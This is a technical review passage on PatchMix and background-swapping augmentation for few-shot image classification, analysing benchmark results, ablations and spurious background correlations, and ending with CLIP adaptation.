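In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases using frozen features from CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, for car pictures that combine different classes and backgrounds. Two pictures with the same class and background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered this to 0.589, and changing only the class lowered it to 0.584. In a 1-shot task, a query whose background differs from that of the correct support image would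 therefore be about as similar to that image as to a picture of the wrong class that shares the query's background. CLIP was not trained with PatchMix, so these figures show only that the problem exists in widely used features.

PatchMix has some protection here because it uses prototypes in training as well as testing. In each training episode, differences in background between the support images disturb the predictions, which encourages the network to reduce those differences in its features. Dense labels have the opposite effect. A patch of grass labelled "dog" has to match the dog prototype, which is an average that includes the ground in the support image. With the 90% correlation, two random dog pictures have the same ground 82% of the time, compared with 18% for a dog and a boat picture. Features for grass and water therefore make it easy to match ground patches to the right prototype,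 which encourages the network to keep them.

### Which way the arrow points

The graph's arrow from $Y$ to $S$ conflicts with the paper's description of $S$ as an influence on the label. *Causal Machine Learning* defines invariant feature learning as a search for features that cause both the image and the label, which fits the description but not the graph. The selection argument holds whichever way the arrow points, because $C$ is a common effect of $Y$ and $Z$ in both cases.

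The causal direction affects which relationship should stay the same in new data. If the features cause the label, the rule for predicting $Y$ from $S$ can stay fixed when some kinds of animal become more common, but if the label causes the features, the rule depends on how common each class is. For example, a blurred animal that looks equally like a dog and a fox has a 50% chance of being a dog when the two are equally common, and an 80% chance when there are four dogs for every fox. Few-shot tasks usually contain equal numbers of each class, so the inconsistency probably matters little in practice, but a statement about invariance should specify which relationship is invariant.

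*The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) notes that in many benchmarks the label causes the features, and recommends choosing a method that matches the benchmark's causal structure. The exception is label-preserving augmentation, which according to the paper should be harmless and often helpful under any causal structure.

PatchMix is label-preserving augmentation only at positions that show an object, where it changes the surroundings and keeps the label. At positions that show only background, it can change the nearby object and keep the original label on the background, which is the reverse of the intended intervention. We can therefore defend only a narrower claim than the theorem, that PatchMix makes distant context less useful to a network when it classifies a visible part of an object. The benefit should be greatest when objects fill most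 of the frame. With small objects, most of the labels in the loss belong to background positions, and excluding those positions would require locating the object first.

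## What PatchMix's experiments show

If PatchMix works by making distant context less useful, it should help most where context is misleading. Xu and colleagues (2022) tested it on standard benchmarks, where nobody controls which contexts appear with each class. Their results therefore measure how much accuracy rises but give only indirect evidence of why it rises.

The PatchMix experiments used a ResNet-12, a 12-layer convolutional network common in few-shot research, trained on 84×84-pixel images. Each score is an average over 2,000 five-class test tasks.

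### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

On miniImageNet, the full method scored 69.38% with one shot and 84.14% with five. The base model, which has the same prototypes and position-by-position loss but no mixing, scored 64.96% and 80.51%. Most of the improvement comes from the mixing, since PatchMix without the two additional modules scored 68.34% and 83.16%.

The lead over the best competing method was much smaller. DeepEMD, which matches regions between images, scored 68.77% and 84.13%. On tieredImageNet, DeepEMD was ahead with one shot (74.29% against 73.48%) and slightly behind with five. PatchMix had the best results there only when combined with distribution calibration, which generates extra support features at test time. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of very small photographs, PatchMix led by 2.47 points with one shot and 1.69 with five.

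The published margins of error, about half a point in 1-shot tasks, reflect the random choice of test tasks, not how much the score would change if someone retrained the network. That change can be large on miniImageNet. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reran ProtoNet without access to the original random seeds and scored 1.14 points below the published result with one shot and 2.08 points below with five.

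### PatchMix compared with CutMix and mixup

The next table gives accuracy on miniImageNet in percent. Manifold mixup averages the network's internal features instead of pixels.

| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, main results | 64.96 | 80.51 |
| Base model, implied by the quoted gains | 65.42 | 79.34 |
| Manifold mixup | 64.53 | 77.95 |
| Mixup | 64.69 | 79.08 |
| CutMix | 65.91 | 79.10 |
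| PatchMix alone | 68.34 | 83.16 |
| Full method | 69.38 | 84.14 |
| IFSL, reimplemented | 64.78 | 80.08 |

The table lists two base models because the paper is inconsistent. Xu and colleagues write that CutMix gained 0.49 points with one shot, and that PatchMix gained 2.92 points with one shot and 3.82 with five. These gains imply baselines of 65.42% and 79.34%. Measured from the base model in the main results, PatchMix gained 3.38 points with one shot and 2.65 with five, so it is unclear whether PatchMix helps more with one shot or with five.

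PatchMix beat CutMix by 2.43 points with one shot and 4.06 with five, a lead that does not depend on the baseline. Both methods paste the same kind of box and differ only in the labels, so greater variety in the images can't explain the whole gain.

But CutMix may be a weak baseline here. If a patch from a boat photo covers a quarter of a dog photo and every position receives the area-weighted label, a position that plainly shows the dog is trained to predict 25% "boat". CutMix can also do badly in few-shot learning for reasons unrelated to a position-by-position loss. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), a network pretrained on ImageNet learned to classify aircraft models from a few images of each. CutMix lowered its accuracy by almost 4 points with one image per class and by at least 8 with five.

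PatchMix had a smaller effect in the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues. They first added patch-level training and random masks over parts of the support images, which together raised accuracy by 2.57 points with one shot and 2.18 with five. Adding PatchMix raised it by another 0.87 and 1.09 points. PatchMix outperformed CutMix by 1.33 and 1.01 points. The effect may be smaller because masking already provided some of the same benefit, though the two papers also use different losses.

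Both papers also added PatchMix to CAN, a few-shot method that uses attention to align support and query images. PatchMix raised CAN's score by 0.80 points with one shot and 0.42 with five in the 2021 paper, and by 2.72 and 1.12 points in the 2022 paper. The 2022 version of CAN scored 65.05% and 81.42% without PatchMix, higher than the 2021 version with it (64.65% and 79.86%), so differences in training can evidently matter as much as the augmentation.

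Another ablation is difficult to reconcile with the causal explanation. Xu and colleagues' network trained only on mixed images scored 68.61% and 83.46%, while one trained on both mixed and original images scored 68.06% and 82.95%. The second network keeps at least 83% of the first's gain over either version of the base model, although they describe its result as similar to the baseline and suggest that the originals prevent it from separating causal from non-causal features. Partly weakening a correlation could still help, as the half swap did for dogs and boats, but most of the gain evidently does not require the complete separation described in the theorem.

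We can learn little about either causal argument from the comparison with IFSL, the classifier adjustment from *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*. The reimplemented IFSL scored slightly below the PatchMix paper's base model, but it ran on top of another few-shot method, MTL. Without a score for MTL alone on the same network, we can't tell whether the adjustment helped or hurt.

### The largest lead is on scenes

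Xu and colleagues also trained on miniImageNet and tested on four other datasets: CUB (birds), Cars, Places (scenes) and Plantae (plants). The table compares the full method with the best competitor listed for each test, always LFT or LRP. LFT varies the network's features during training to imitate new domains, and LRP uses explanations of the network's predictions to guide training.

| Test dataset | PatchMix, 1-shot | Best competitor, 1-shot | PatchMix, 5-shot | Best competitor, 5-shot |
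|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 49.47 | 48.29 | 68.90 | 66.98 |
| Cars | 33.78 | 32.78 | 46.78 | 46.20 |
| Places | 60.65 | 55.77 | 77.59 | 74.45 |
| Plantae | 40.22 | 37.49 | 56.01 | 54.46 |

PatchMix led in all eight comparisons. Its lead was by far the largest on Places, at 4.88 points in the 1-shot test. Xu and colleagues report 5.82 points, which is the lead over LRP, but LFT did better than LRP on this test. PatchMix made 11% fewer errors than the best competitor on Places, 4% fewer on Plantae, and about 2% fewer on CUB and Cars.

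This is hard to reconcile with the claim that PatchMix works by discarding context. Sand and water are what make a scene a beach. According to the theorem, training on miniImageNet should remove non-causal features from the representation, which for most miniImageNet classes include sand, grass and water. A network without those features should do worse on Places.

Many scenes contain telltale objects, such as a bed in a bedroom, so a network with better features for objects might also recognise more scenes. This is a better reply than saying that sand becomes a causal feature when the class is "beach". Sand is causal for that label, but the network learned its features before that label was introduced, and a prototype can use sand only if the features still encode it.

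The result is easier to reconcile with the earlier argument that PatchMix's labels encourage the network to keep features for grass and water. Averaging predictions over the whole picture also does less harm when nearly all of it belongs to the scene.

The cross-domain results do not include the base model, so none of this establishes that PatchMix caused the lead. The competitors may also have used a weaker network. Liu and colleagues listed LFT's miniImageNet score under ResNet-10, which has fewer layers than PatchMix's network. Testing the base model on Places would show how much of the 4.88-point lead comes from mixing.

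### Variance within classes

Xu and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that PatchMix learns causal features. One is the variance of feature vectors within each class. In a well-trained network, features of images from the same class tend to converge on a single point, a pattern known as neural collapse. This collapse is usually weaker for novel classes. For a ResNet-12 on miniImageNet, *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning* (2023) reports a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of 0.93 for base classes and 2.10 for novel ones.

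PatchMix narrowed this gap by raising within-class variance on base classes and lowering it on novel classes. The base-class variance was about 17% higher than the base model's during the first 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and about 5% higher during the last ten. The novel-class variance started higher than the base model's but fell below it after about seven epochs and ended much lower. The novel-class figures are averages over 20 random draws of five classes. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-FS. Xu and colleagues reason that context varies among images of a novel class, so features that don't depend on context should vary less.

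However, low variance does not imply that features are causal, because context can vary less than the object does. In the data on dogs and boats, the within-class variance is 0.36 for the context coordinate and 1 for the object coordinate. Context is still lower after dividing by the squared distance between the class averages, at 0.14 compared with 0.25 for the object. By this measure, a network that used only grass and water would appear to have learned the better features.

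*For Better or For Worse?* (2024) demonstrates the problem in training by replacing one colour value in the corner of every training image with a small number that identified the label. Linear classifiers trained with mixup, or with slightly softened labels, came to rely on that value alone because it did not vary within a class.

The variance results also add less to the accuracy results than they seem to. A prototype classifier does well when each class is compact relative to the distances between classes, so almost anything that improves its accuracy on novel classes is likely to lower this relative variance. We would also expect any augmentation that makes the training images harder to fit to raise variance on the base classes. Xu and colleagues plotted CutMix and mixup alongside PatchMix for the base classes, but compared PatchMix only with the base model for the novel classes, so we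 don't know whether the drop in novel-class variance is specific to PatchMix.

### Feature maps

The other evidence is a set of feature maps for a few novel images. The strongest responses lie on the object with PatchMix and are scattered without it. Liu and colleagues had published similar heat maps in 2021, but they compared their whole method with a plain baseline, so the difference could have come from patch-level training or masking.

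The pictures suggest that PatchMix helps a network find the object, but they are selected examples without a localisation score, whereas Yue and colleagues measured localisation for IFSL across whole benchmarks. Better localisation is also not evidence that a method separates causal from non-causal features, because CutMix improves localisation too and, according to Xu and colleagues, cannot separate them.

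### What else could explain the gain

An alternative explanation is regularisation, which means anything that makes it harder for a network to memorise its training images. Hidden objects and unpredictable boxes should do this, which would explain the higher variance on base classes and perhaps the smaller gain in 2021, when the supports were already masked. The comparison with CutMix suggests that regularisation can't be the whole explanation, unless CutMix's labels hurt its performance.

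A second alternative explanation is that PatchMix trains the network to recognise small parts of an object and to distinguish neighbouring regions. The model relies on this ability at test time, and PatchMix's label map trains it directly, unlike CutMix's label. This would explain why PatchMix outperforms CutMix and produces tidier feature maps, even if the network still used grass to recognise dogs.

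Xu and colleagues also tested an unsupervised version, which clusters unlabelled base images. It scored 41.73% with one shot and 55.92% with five, about two points above the best competitors. The clusters may group images by background as well as by object, so what is treated as a class could itself be a context. This makes the gain easier to explain by regularisation or localisation than by the removal of context.

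### A test that would separate the explanations

The experiment needs control over backgrounds. Researchers could cut objects out of their photographs and place them on new backgrounds, with a chosen correlation between class and background in base training. They would then train the base model and PatchMix several times each, with everything else equal. In the test tasks, some queries would have the same background as the correct support image and others would have the background of a wrong one. The explanations predict different changes in accuracy relative to the base model:

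| Effect of PatchMix | Query has the correct support's background | Query has a wrong support's background |
|---|---|---|
| Less use of context | Little gain, or a loss | Large gain |
| Stronger regularisation | Gain | Similar gain |
| Better localisation | Gain, mainly for small objects | Gain, mainly for small objects |

If PatchMix reduces the use of context, its advantage on images with misleading backgrounds should also grow as the correlation between background and class in base training gets stronger. Cropping all test images to a fixed margin around the object would remove most of the benefit of locating the object, while leaving some background that could mislead the model.

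A further control would take patches only from images of the same class. Dog images would then receive patches from other dog images, mostly on grass, so the training images would still be varied and partly covered, but class and context would stay correlated. If most of the gain remained, breaking that correlation could not be its main cause. If the gain disappeared, localisation could still explain it, because patches from the same class do not teach the network to tell two classes apart within an image.

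*SpurAudio* (2026), a few-shot audio benchmark, is a precedent for this kind of test because it changes the pairing of sounds and backgrounds between support and query. The accuracy of a simple fine-tuned baseline fell from 60.10% to 53.43% with one shot and from 75.79% to 63.14% with five, so the loss was larger with more examples. Every method lost more accuracy when the correlation was stronger. Xu and colleagues have released PatchMix's code and trained weights, so others could run the test-time half of the experiment without training a network.

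### Where the benchmarks stand now

No rerun of PatchMix appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *InstructMixup* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) cites PatchMix as a method that isolates causal features in few-shot learning, but does not include it in its main comparisons of augmentation methods. Its "few-shot" test keeps at least 10% of the images in CIFAR-100, or 50 per class, which is much easier than learning from one or five images per class.

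PatchMix's scores were competitive for a ResNet-12 in 2022 but are no longer close to the best. *Counterfactual Generation Framework for Few-Shot Learning* (2023), another augmentation method with a causal motivation, reported 80.12% and 86.13% on miniImageNet. *F2SST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 89.27% and 97.41% on miniImageNet, and 85.25% and 95.73% on tieredImageNet. It used a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and added information about the image's spatial frequencies.

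The F2SST result is 17 points above the next-best 1-shot score with the same type of network, so it needs independent confirmation. The F2SST comparison omits PatchMix but includes COSOC, which has almost the same 1-shot accuracy as PatchMix on a ResNet-12 and is one point more accurate with five shots. If the F2SST scores are confirmed, the method misclassifies only 2.6% of 5-shot queries on miniImageNet, which leaves little room to measure differences between augmentation methods on that benchmark.

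## Swapping the background and keeping the label

When PatchMix pastes a patch of water into a dog picture, the patch keeps the label "boat". A label-preserving swap puts the dog itself on the water and labels the whole picture "dog". With perfect cut-outs and random donors, this would remove the link between class and background entirely, as the calculation for dogs and boats showed. Real swaps have five steps, and most of them can go wrong:

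1. Find the object, usually by making a mask that marks its pixels.
2. Choose a donor image.
3. Remove the donor's own object and fill the hole, so that only background remains.
4. Paste the object onto that background.
5. Keep the object's label.

### Training on randomised backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a set of images that separates the effect of a wrong background from the effect of cutting and pasting. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training and 450 test images each. They cut out the objects with GrabCut, a standard segmentation algorithm, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class. In Mixed-Next, it always comes from the next class on a fixed list,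 so every dog might have a background from a bird photograph.

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images have the same rough edges, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much a network relies on a matching background. The difference was 6 to 14 points for five networks pretrained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for five trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the difference was smaller for the pretrained networks. Training on finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

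They also trained one network on each version of the data and tested it on all the others. The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 11%. The last column uses pictures that contain only background.

| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
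| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

Training on random backgrounds raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 18 points. The Mixed-Same row rules out greater variety as the explanation. The Mixed-Same training images also combine objects with new backgrounds, but class and background stay correlated, and accuracy on Mixed-Rand was slightly lower than after training on the original images. The PatchMix experiments lack this kind of control.

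The same row also suggests that most of the accuracy lost on original photographs comes from rough cut-outs and the difference between pasted and real pictures. The network trained on Mixed-Rand was 12.7 points worse on original photographs than the network trained on originals. The one trained on Mixed-Same was 10.9 points worse, although Mixed-Same keeps the correlation between background and label. Randomising the pairing lowered accuracy on originals by only another 1.8 points and raised it on Mixed-Rand by 20.

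The Mixed-Next results confirm that the choice of donor matters. The network trained on Mixed-Next learned the new pairing of background and label as a shortcut. It scored 78.1% when the pairing held but only 52.3% on original photographs, and it did worse than chance on backgrounds alone.

Newer networks still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked each combination by how different the object's class is from the background's original class. They measured this difference using the class weights of ten trained classifiers. All 35 models they tested, including vision transformers and CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairings. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size, its position and visible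 edges around it.

### Masks from a trained classifier

Xiao and colleagues started from the boxes that ImageNet provides around many objects. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) finds the object without boxes or hand-drawn masks. Its method, DaC, takes a network trained in the ordinary way and uses an attribution map to score each pixel by its influence on the prediction. DaC hides the least influential 20% of pixels, then 40%, 60% and 80%, and records the loss each time. If the loss stays near zero up to 60% and jumps at 80%, DaC keeps the most influential 40%.

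The kept region may be the object or the background, depending on which is easier to learn. On Waterbirds, the network's predictions depended more on the bird than on its surroundings. On Dominoes, where each picture combines a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matches the label 90% of the time, the predictions depended more on the digit. DaC therefore runs twice, once with the masks as they are and once with them inverted, and keeps the version with the better worst-group accuracy on validation data. It needs context labels for the validation images but not for the training images.

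Let $x$ be an image with mask $m$, let $x'$ be a donor from a different class with mask $m'$, and let $b$ be the average colour of the current batch of images. The combined image is

$$\hat{x} = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot(1-m')\odot x' + (1-m)\odot m' \odot b$$

The first term keeps the object, the second adds the donor's background, and the third fills the rest of the hole where the donor's object was. DaC combines only images with a low loss. Most of these show an object on its usual background, so exchanging their backgrounds produces rare pairings such as waterbirds on land. The method then retrains only the network's final layer, weighting the original images by 1 in the loss and the combined images by $\alpha$.

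The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with furniture and other objects, and its test backgrounds do not appear in training. In this version of CelebA, the class is hair colour (blond or not) and the context is gender. MaskTune hides the image regions that most influence an ordinary network, then trains it further. DFR retrains the final layer on data with equal numbers from each group.

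| Method | Context labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8 | 41.7 | 61.3 | 72.8 |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4 | 79.4 | 66.3 | 65.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 | – |
| DFR | Validation, also used to train | 92.3 | 88.3 | 72.8 | 90.0 |
| DaC | Validation | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 | 89.2 |

DaC matched DFR on Waterbirds, nearly matched it on Dominoes and beat it on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network relied mainly on the bird but still misclassified 29% of images in its worst group, so a localisation map is weak evidence about whether a network uses shortcuts.

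Any $\alpha$ of at least 1 brought most of the improvement, and tuning on validation data selected values from 5 to 10. Values this high are odd if each swap fully replaces the background. With the 0.8 correlation of the dogs and boats, and donors only from the other class, the correlation in the weighted data would be $0.8(1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$, which is zero at $\alpha$ = 1 and −0.65 at $\alpha$ = 10, a strong shortcut in the opposite direction. The coarse masks probably keep some of the original background around the object, so that each combined image is only a partial swap and the method needs many of them.

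### Masks learned from a few hundred images

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a separate small network to find the object. For Waterbirds, one person spent a little over four hours annotating 287 of the 4,795 training images, marking which squares of a 16×16 grid contained part of the bird. The network learned from these annotations and produced masks for the whole training set.

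AutoBackSwap makes two masks per image. A strict one cuts out the object with as little background as possible, and a generous one removes every trace of the object from the background. A generative network then fills the hole. For each training example, the method picks a random object, rotates, resizes and moves it, and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class. It needs no context labels because the class of the background image stands in for the context.

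Roder and Schweighofer tested the method on the usual Waterbirds data and on a version without the 240 training images that show a bird on the unusual background. In the table, "exact masks" refers to a method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that uses the true outline of every bird. The numbers are worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | With unusual pairings | Without unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
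| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Mixup, CutMix and colour changes | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| DFR | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Exact masks | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Without counterexamples, Group DRO and DFR have no rare groups to upweight, and they did worse than ordinary training. AutoBackSwap lost less than a point, which is the clearest evidence for the main theoretical advantage of a swap. These scores may not be directly comparable with those in other papers, because Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. That may be why their Group DRO score is 9 points below the one in *Decompose-and-Compose*. But they tuned the other settings using worst-group accuracy, so AutoBackSwap also relied partly on context labels.

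The second row fits the earlier calculations, in which mixup preserved the shortcut and CutMix could create one. On Spawrious, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, the same combination of augmentations lowered worst-group accuracy by 22 to 58 points in all six tests. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the combination makes models rely more on the background. Underfitting does not explain the Waterbirds result, since validation accuracy was about the same with and without the augmentations. But Roder and Schweighofer tested the three augmentations only together. The combination also did slightly better than ordinary training when they used a vision transformer on the usual Waterbirds data.

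AutoBackSwap beat ordinary training by 10 to 38 points in five of the six Spawrious tests and matched it in the easiest. On a new dataset of computer-generated vehicles, ordinary training scored 9.5% and AutoBackSwap scored 87.2%, or 90.1% with exact masks.

The ablations on Waterbirds suggest that the mask matters much more than the filling or the donor. Replacing the generative network with a patch of average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points, and choosing donors by true background, by class or at random changed it by less than one point. Grids of 8×8 or coarser lowered it substantially.

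We should be cautious about applying these results to photographs. All Waterbirds images, including the test images, were made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. A network trained on swapped images is therefore tested on the same kind of image, so the 11-point drop that *Noise or Signal* found from pasting is unlikely to appear. Dominoes has the same limitation, since every image in it is a composite. MetaShift consists of ordinary photographs, so DaC's 17-point gain there is better evidence.

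### Moving features instead of pixels

Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, avoid masks by changing feature vectors. For an image of class $y$ with features $h$, and another class $c$, they define augmented features

$$h' \sim \mathcal{N}\big(h + \lambda\alpha\mu_c,\; \lambda(\Sigma_y + \alpha\Sigma_c)\big)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, $\Sigma_y$ and $\Sigma_c$ describe the variation within classes $y$ and $c$, $\lambda$ sets the overall strength, and $\alpha$ is larger when the image already resembles class $c$. For example, a dog's features move towards those of boats, but the label stays "dog". Zhou and colleagues derive an approximate loss for infinitely many such samples, so they don't need to generate any, and training takes only 5% to 7% longer.

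Moving a dog image towards the average boat image weakens both the object and context cues, because the average contains a boat as well as water. In the dogs-and-boats data, its object coordinate is −1 and its context coordinate is −0.8. If $\alpha$ were the same for every image, the gap between the classes would shrink by the same proportion in both coordinates, and the added noise would have the same shape as the existing variation. The least-squares predictor would still give the context 2.2 times the weight of the object.

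In this linear case, the method can reduce the network's reliance on the shortcut only by treating some images differently from others. A dog on water resembles a boat more than a dog on grass does, so the method moves it further, making it harder for the network to classify correctly. This is much like giving rare images more weight.

Zhou and colleagues report good worst-group accuracies, though not far ahead of the best competitors. Their method reaches 90.7% on Waterbirds, against 90.6% for Group DRO, and 75.3% on Colored MNIST, against 73.3% for LISA. They give no margins of error for these results. Their ablations use only the CIFAR datasets, so we do not know whether the movement towards other classes produced the gains on Waterbirds.

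### Re-pairing unedited images

Another way to avoid masks is to leave every image alone and choose which ones appear together. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, extract attributes from a vision-language model's descriptions of the training images, much as they did for miniImageNet. They then check how much a classifier's accuracy on a class depends on each attribute:

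$$\gamma = \tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy with the attribute}}{\text{accuracy without it}}\right|$$

If a classifier recognises 90% of the dogs on grass and 45% of the other dogs, the score for dog and grass is 0.6. The score is zero when the two accuracies are equal.

Zheng and colleagues use high-scoring pairs to build training tasks in which the support and query sets have different correlations. The support set might show dogs on grass and boats on water, and the query set dogs on water and boats on grass. A classifier that relies on the background fails on the queries, so training reduces this reliance.

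The method creates no artefacts, but it needs at least a few images of dogs on water. It also depends on the vision-language model's descriptions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that such models may perform poorly on specialised images. The score does not show that an attribute is non-causal, so a bird's wing can score as high as a background.

### How a swap can fail

A wrong mask can reverse the effect of the procedure. *Decompose-and-Compose* (DaC) then keeps the background, replaces the object and trains the classifier to predict the label from the background. In the paper's supplement, inverting the masks lowered worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation data from 88.4% to 22.6%. For Dominoes, the inverted masks were the correct ones and gave 89.2%, compared with 19.6% for the uninverted masks.

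Ordinary validation data might not reveal the mistake, because a classifier that uses only the background can score higher on it than one that uses only the object, as would happen with the dogs and boats. DaC's use of context labels for validation is therefore more important than it sounds.

Smaller errors in the mask matter more when it covers too little than when it covers too much. When Roder and Schweighofer trained their detector on masks that included too much background, accuracy barely fell. It fell much further when the masks included only squares completely filled by the bird, probably because these masks cut away the bird's outline and left pieces of it in the donor backgrounds.

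Pasting can also introduce new cues. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against black backgrounds and found that it classified 23% of background-only pictures correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing. The network could apparently infer the missing object's size, a clue to its class, from the filled box. They also avoided generative filling because a generative model that has seen many insects on flowers might fill a hole in a flower with an insect. AutoBackSwap's generous second mask and random resizing should reduce both problems.

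Some backgrounds carry useful information. In *Noise or Signal*, about 35% of images needed their background for a correct classification, while the background misled the network on only about 3%. Bersch and colleagues found that putting objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. Part of this drop may again come from the editing, but a blurred animal on a branch is more likely to be a bird than a fish, and a network that ignores the branch loses that evidence. Whether it should ignore the branch depends on whether animals will appear in the same kinds of places in new data, which the training images cannot establish.

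Swapping the background cannot remove a spurious feature of the object itself. DaC was weakest on CelebA, where the object is the hair. According to the counts in the supplement to *Decompose-and-Compose*, about 8% of people without blond hair are bald or wear a hat, compared with 0.6% of blond people. Wavy hair is also more common among blond people, at 46% compared with 29%. A network can therefore use the amount and shape of the hair to predict its colour, and replacing the face does not prevent this.

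An intervention can even strengthen a correlation that it was not meant to affect. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2022) describes this risk for text examples that people have edited just enough to change the label. In one task, a model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Editors can easily produce a contradiction by inserting a word such as "not". If many do this, negation words become more strongly correlated with the label "contradiction", which makes them a better shortcut for the model.

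The equivalent risk for images is that the editing differs by class. Suppose a detector cuts out dogs cleanly but leaves a rim of water around every boat. After the swap, the new background no longer predicts the class, but the thin blue outline does. Checking only the new backgrounds would miss this.

### From familiar classes to novel ones

Nearly all of these experiments use the same classes in training and testing, with hundreds or thousands of images of each. Swapping during base training is the easiest part to transfer to few-shot learning. Base classes have plenty of images to supply objects and backgrounds, and drawing backgrounds at random from 64 classes makes a reversed correlation unlikely. This would require a larger set of masks, since the 287 marked images covered only birds. Swapping would also have to skip classes such as "bookshop".

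The benefit is less certain to reach novel classes. DaC changes only the final layer, which a prototype classifier discards, so its gains in this form would disappear. AutoBackSwap and training on Mixed-Rand change the whole network and might produce better features. But both papers measured accuracy with the classifier trained alongside those features, and Deng and colleagues showed how easily a new classifier can pick up a shortcut that the old one had ignored. The missing experiment is to freeze the features after training on swapped images, build prototypes for new classes, and test them on queries with misleading backgrounds.

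Re-pairing is well suited to few-shot training because episodes already have a support and a query set. In the opening example, the labelled dog on grass is at (1, 2) and the labelled fox on snow is at (0, 0). Shrinking the background coordinate of grass from 2 to 1 raises the loss on a query dog on grass from 0.007 to 0.13, so an ordinary episode rewards the network for keeping the background. The same change lowers the loss on a query dog on snow from 3.05 to 0.69. Building base episodes from such queries would therefore push the network to drop the background, without any masks. Prototypes also give some protection against overcorrection, because a background mismatch cannot count as evidence for a class in a distance-based classifier.

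Swaps could also be useful at test time, when applied to the support images. If we paste the dog and the fox onto both backgrounds and average the results, the dog prototype moves to (1, 1) and the fox prototype to (0, 1). The dog on snow is then at a squared distance of 1 from the dog prototype and 2 from the fox prototype, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the features of object and background add together, the background cancels out of the comparison because every prototype contains the same average background. The average must also include each object's original background. If the dog appeared only on snow and the fox only on grass, the classifier would call an ordinary dog on grass a fox.

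A 5-way 1-shot task would need only five masks for this, few enough to draw by hand. None of the papers discussed here tested the idea. The prototypes would also come from pasted pictures while the queries would be real photographs, a difference that hurt performance in *Noise or Signal*.

Automatic masks are harder to obtain for novel classes. A detector trained on birds can't be expected to find a vase, and DaC's masks come from a classifier already trained on the classes. A general segmentation model can find an object from its name. SAM3, which Roder and Schweighofer used to outline the dogs in Spawrious, missed fewer than one in a thousand. But such a model has already learned what a dog looks like, so a task that uses it no longer measures what a classifier can learn from one labelled photograph.

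## Few-shot adaptation of large pretrained models

Like that segmentation model, most of the encoders that researchers now adapt with a few labelled images were pretrained on data that included dogs. CLIP, for example, learned from 400 million image-text pairs. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify an image without labelled examples, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

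A large pretrained encoder has already been trained, so there may be no separate base classes on which to use PatchMix or swap backgrounds. The classes in a task are also rarely new to the encoder. A few labelled images of dogs, for example, add little to how it represents dogs, and mainly determine how much weight a classifier gives to existing features.

### Shortcuts from pretraining, prompts and support images

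A text vector works like a prototype that does not depend on any single photograph. Suppose, as an idealisation, that it equals the average vector of the class's images in the pretraining data. If half of the dogs and half of the foxes in those data stood on grass, the two prototypes from the opening example move to (1, 1) and (0, 1). The dog on snow, at (1, 0), is then at a squared distance of 1 from "dog" and 2 from "fox", so the classifier correctly labels it "dog". If 80% of the dogs and 20% of the foxes stood on grass, the prototypes are (1, 1.6) and (0, 0.4). The squared distances are then 2.56 and 1.16, so the classifier again labels it "fox". Using text therefore avoids dependence on the background of one photograph but retains the bias of the pretraining data, which *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* treats as a confounder.

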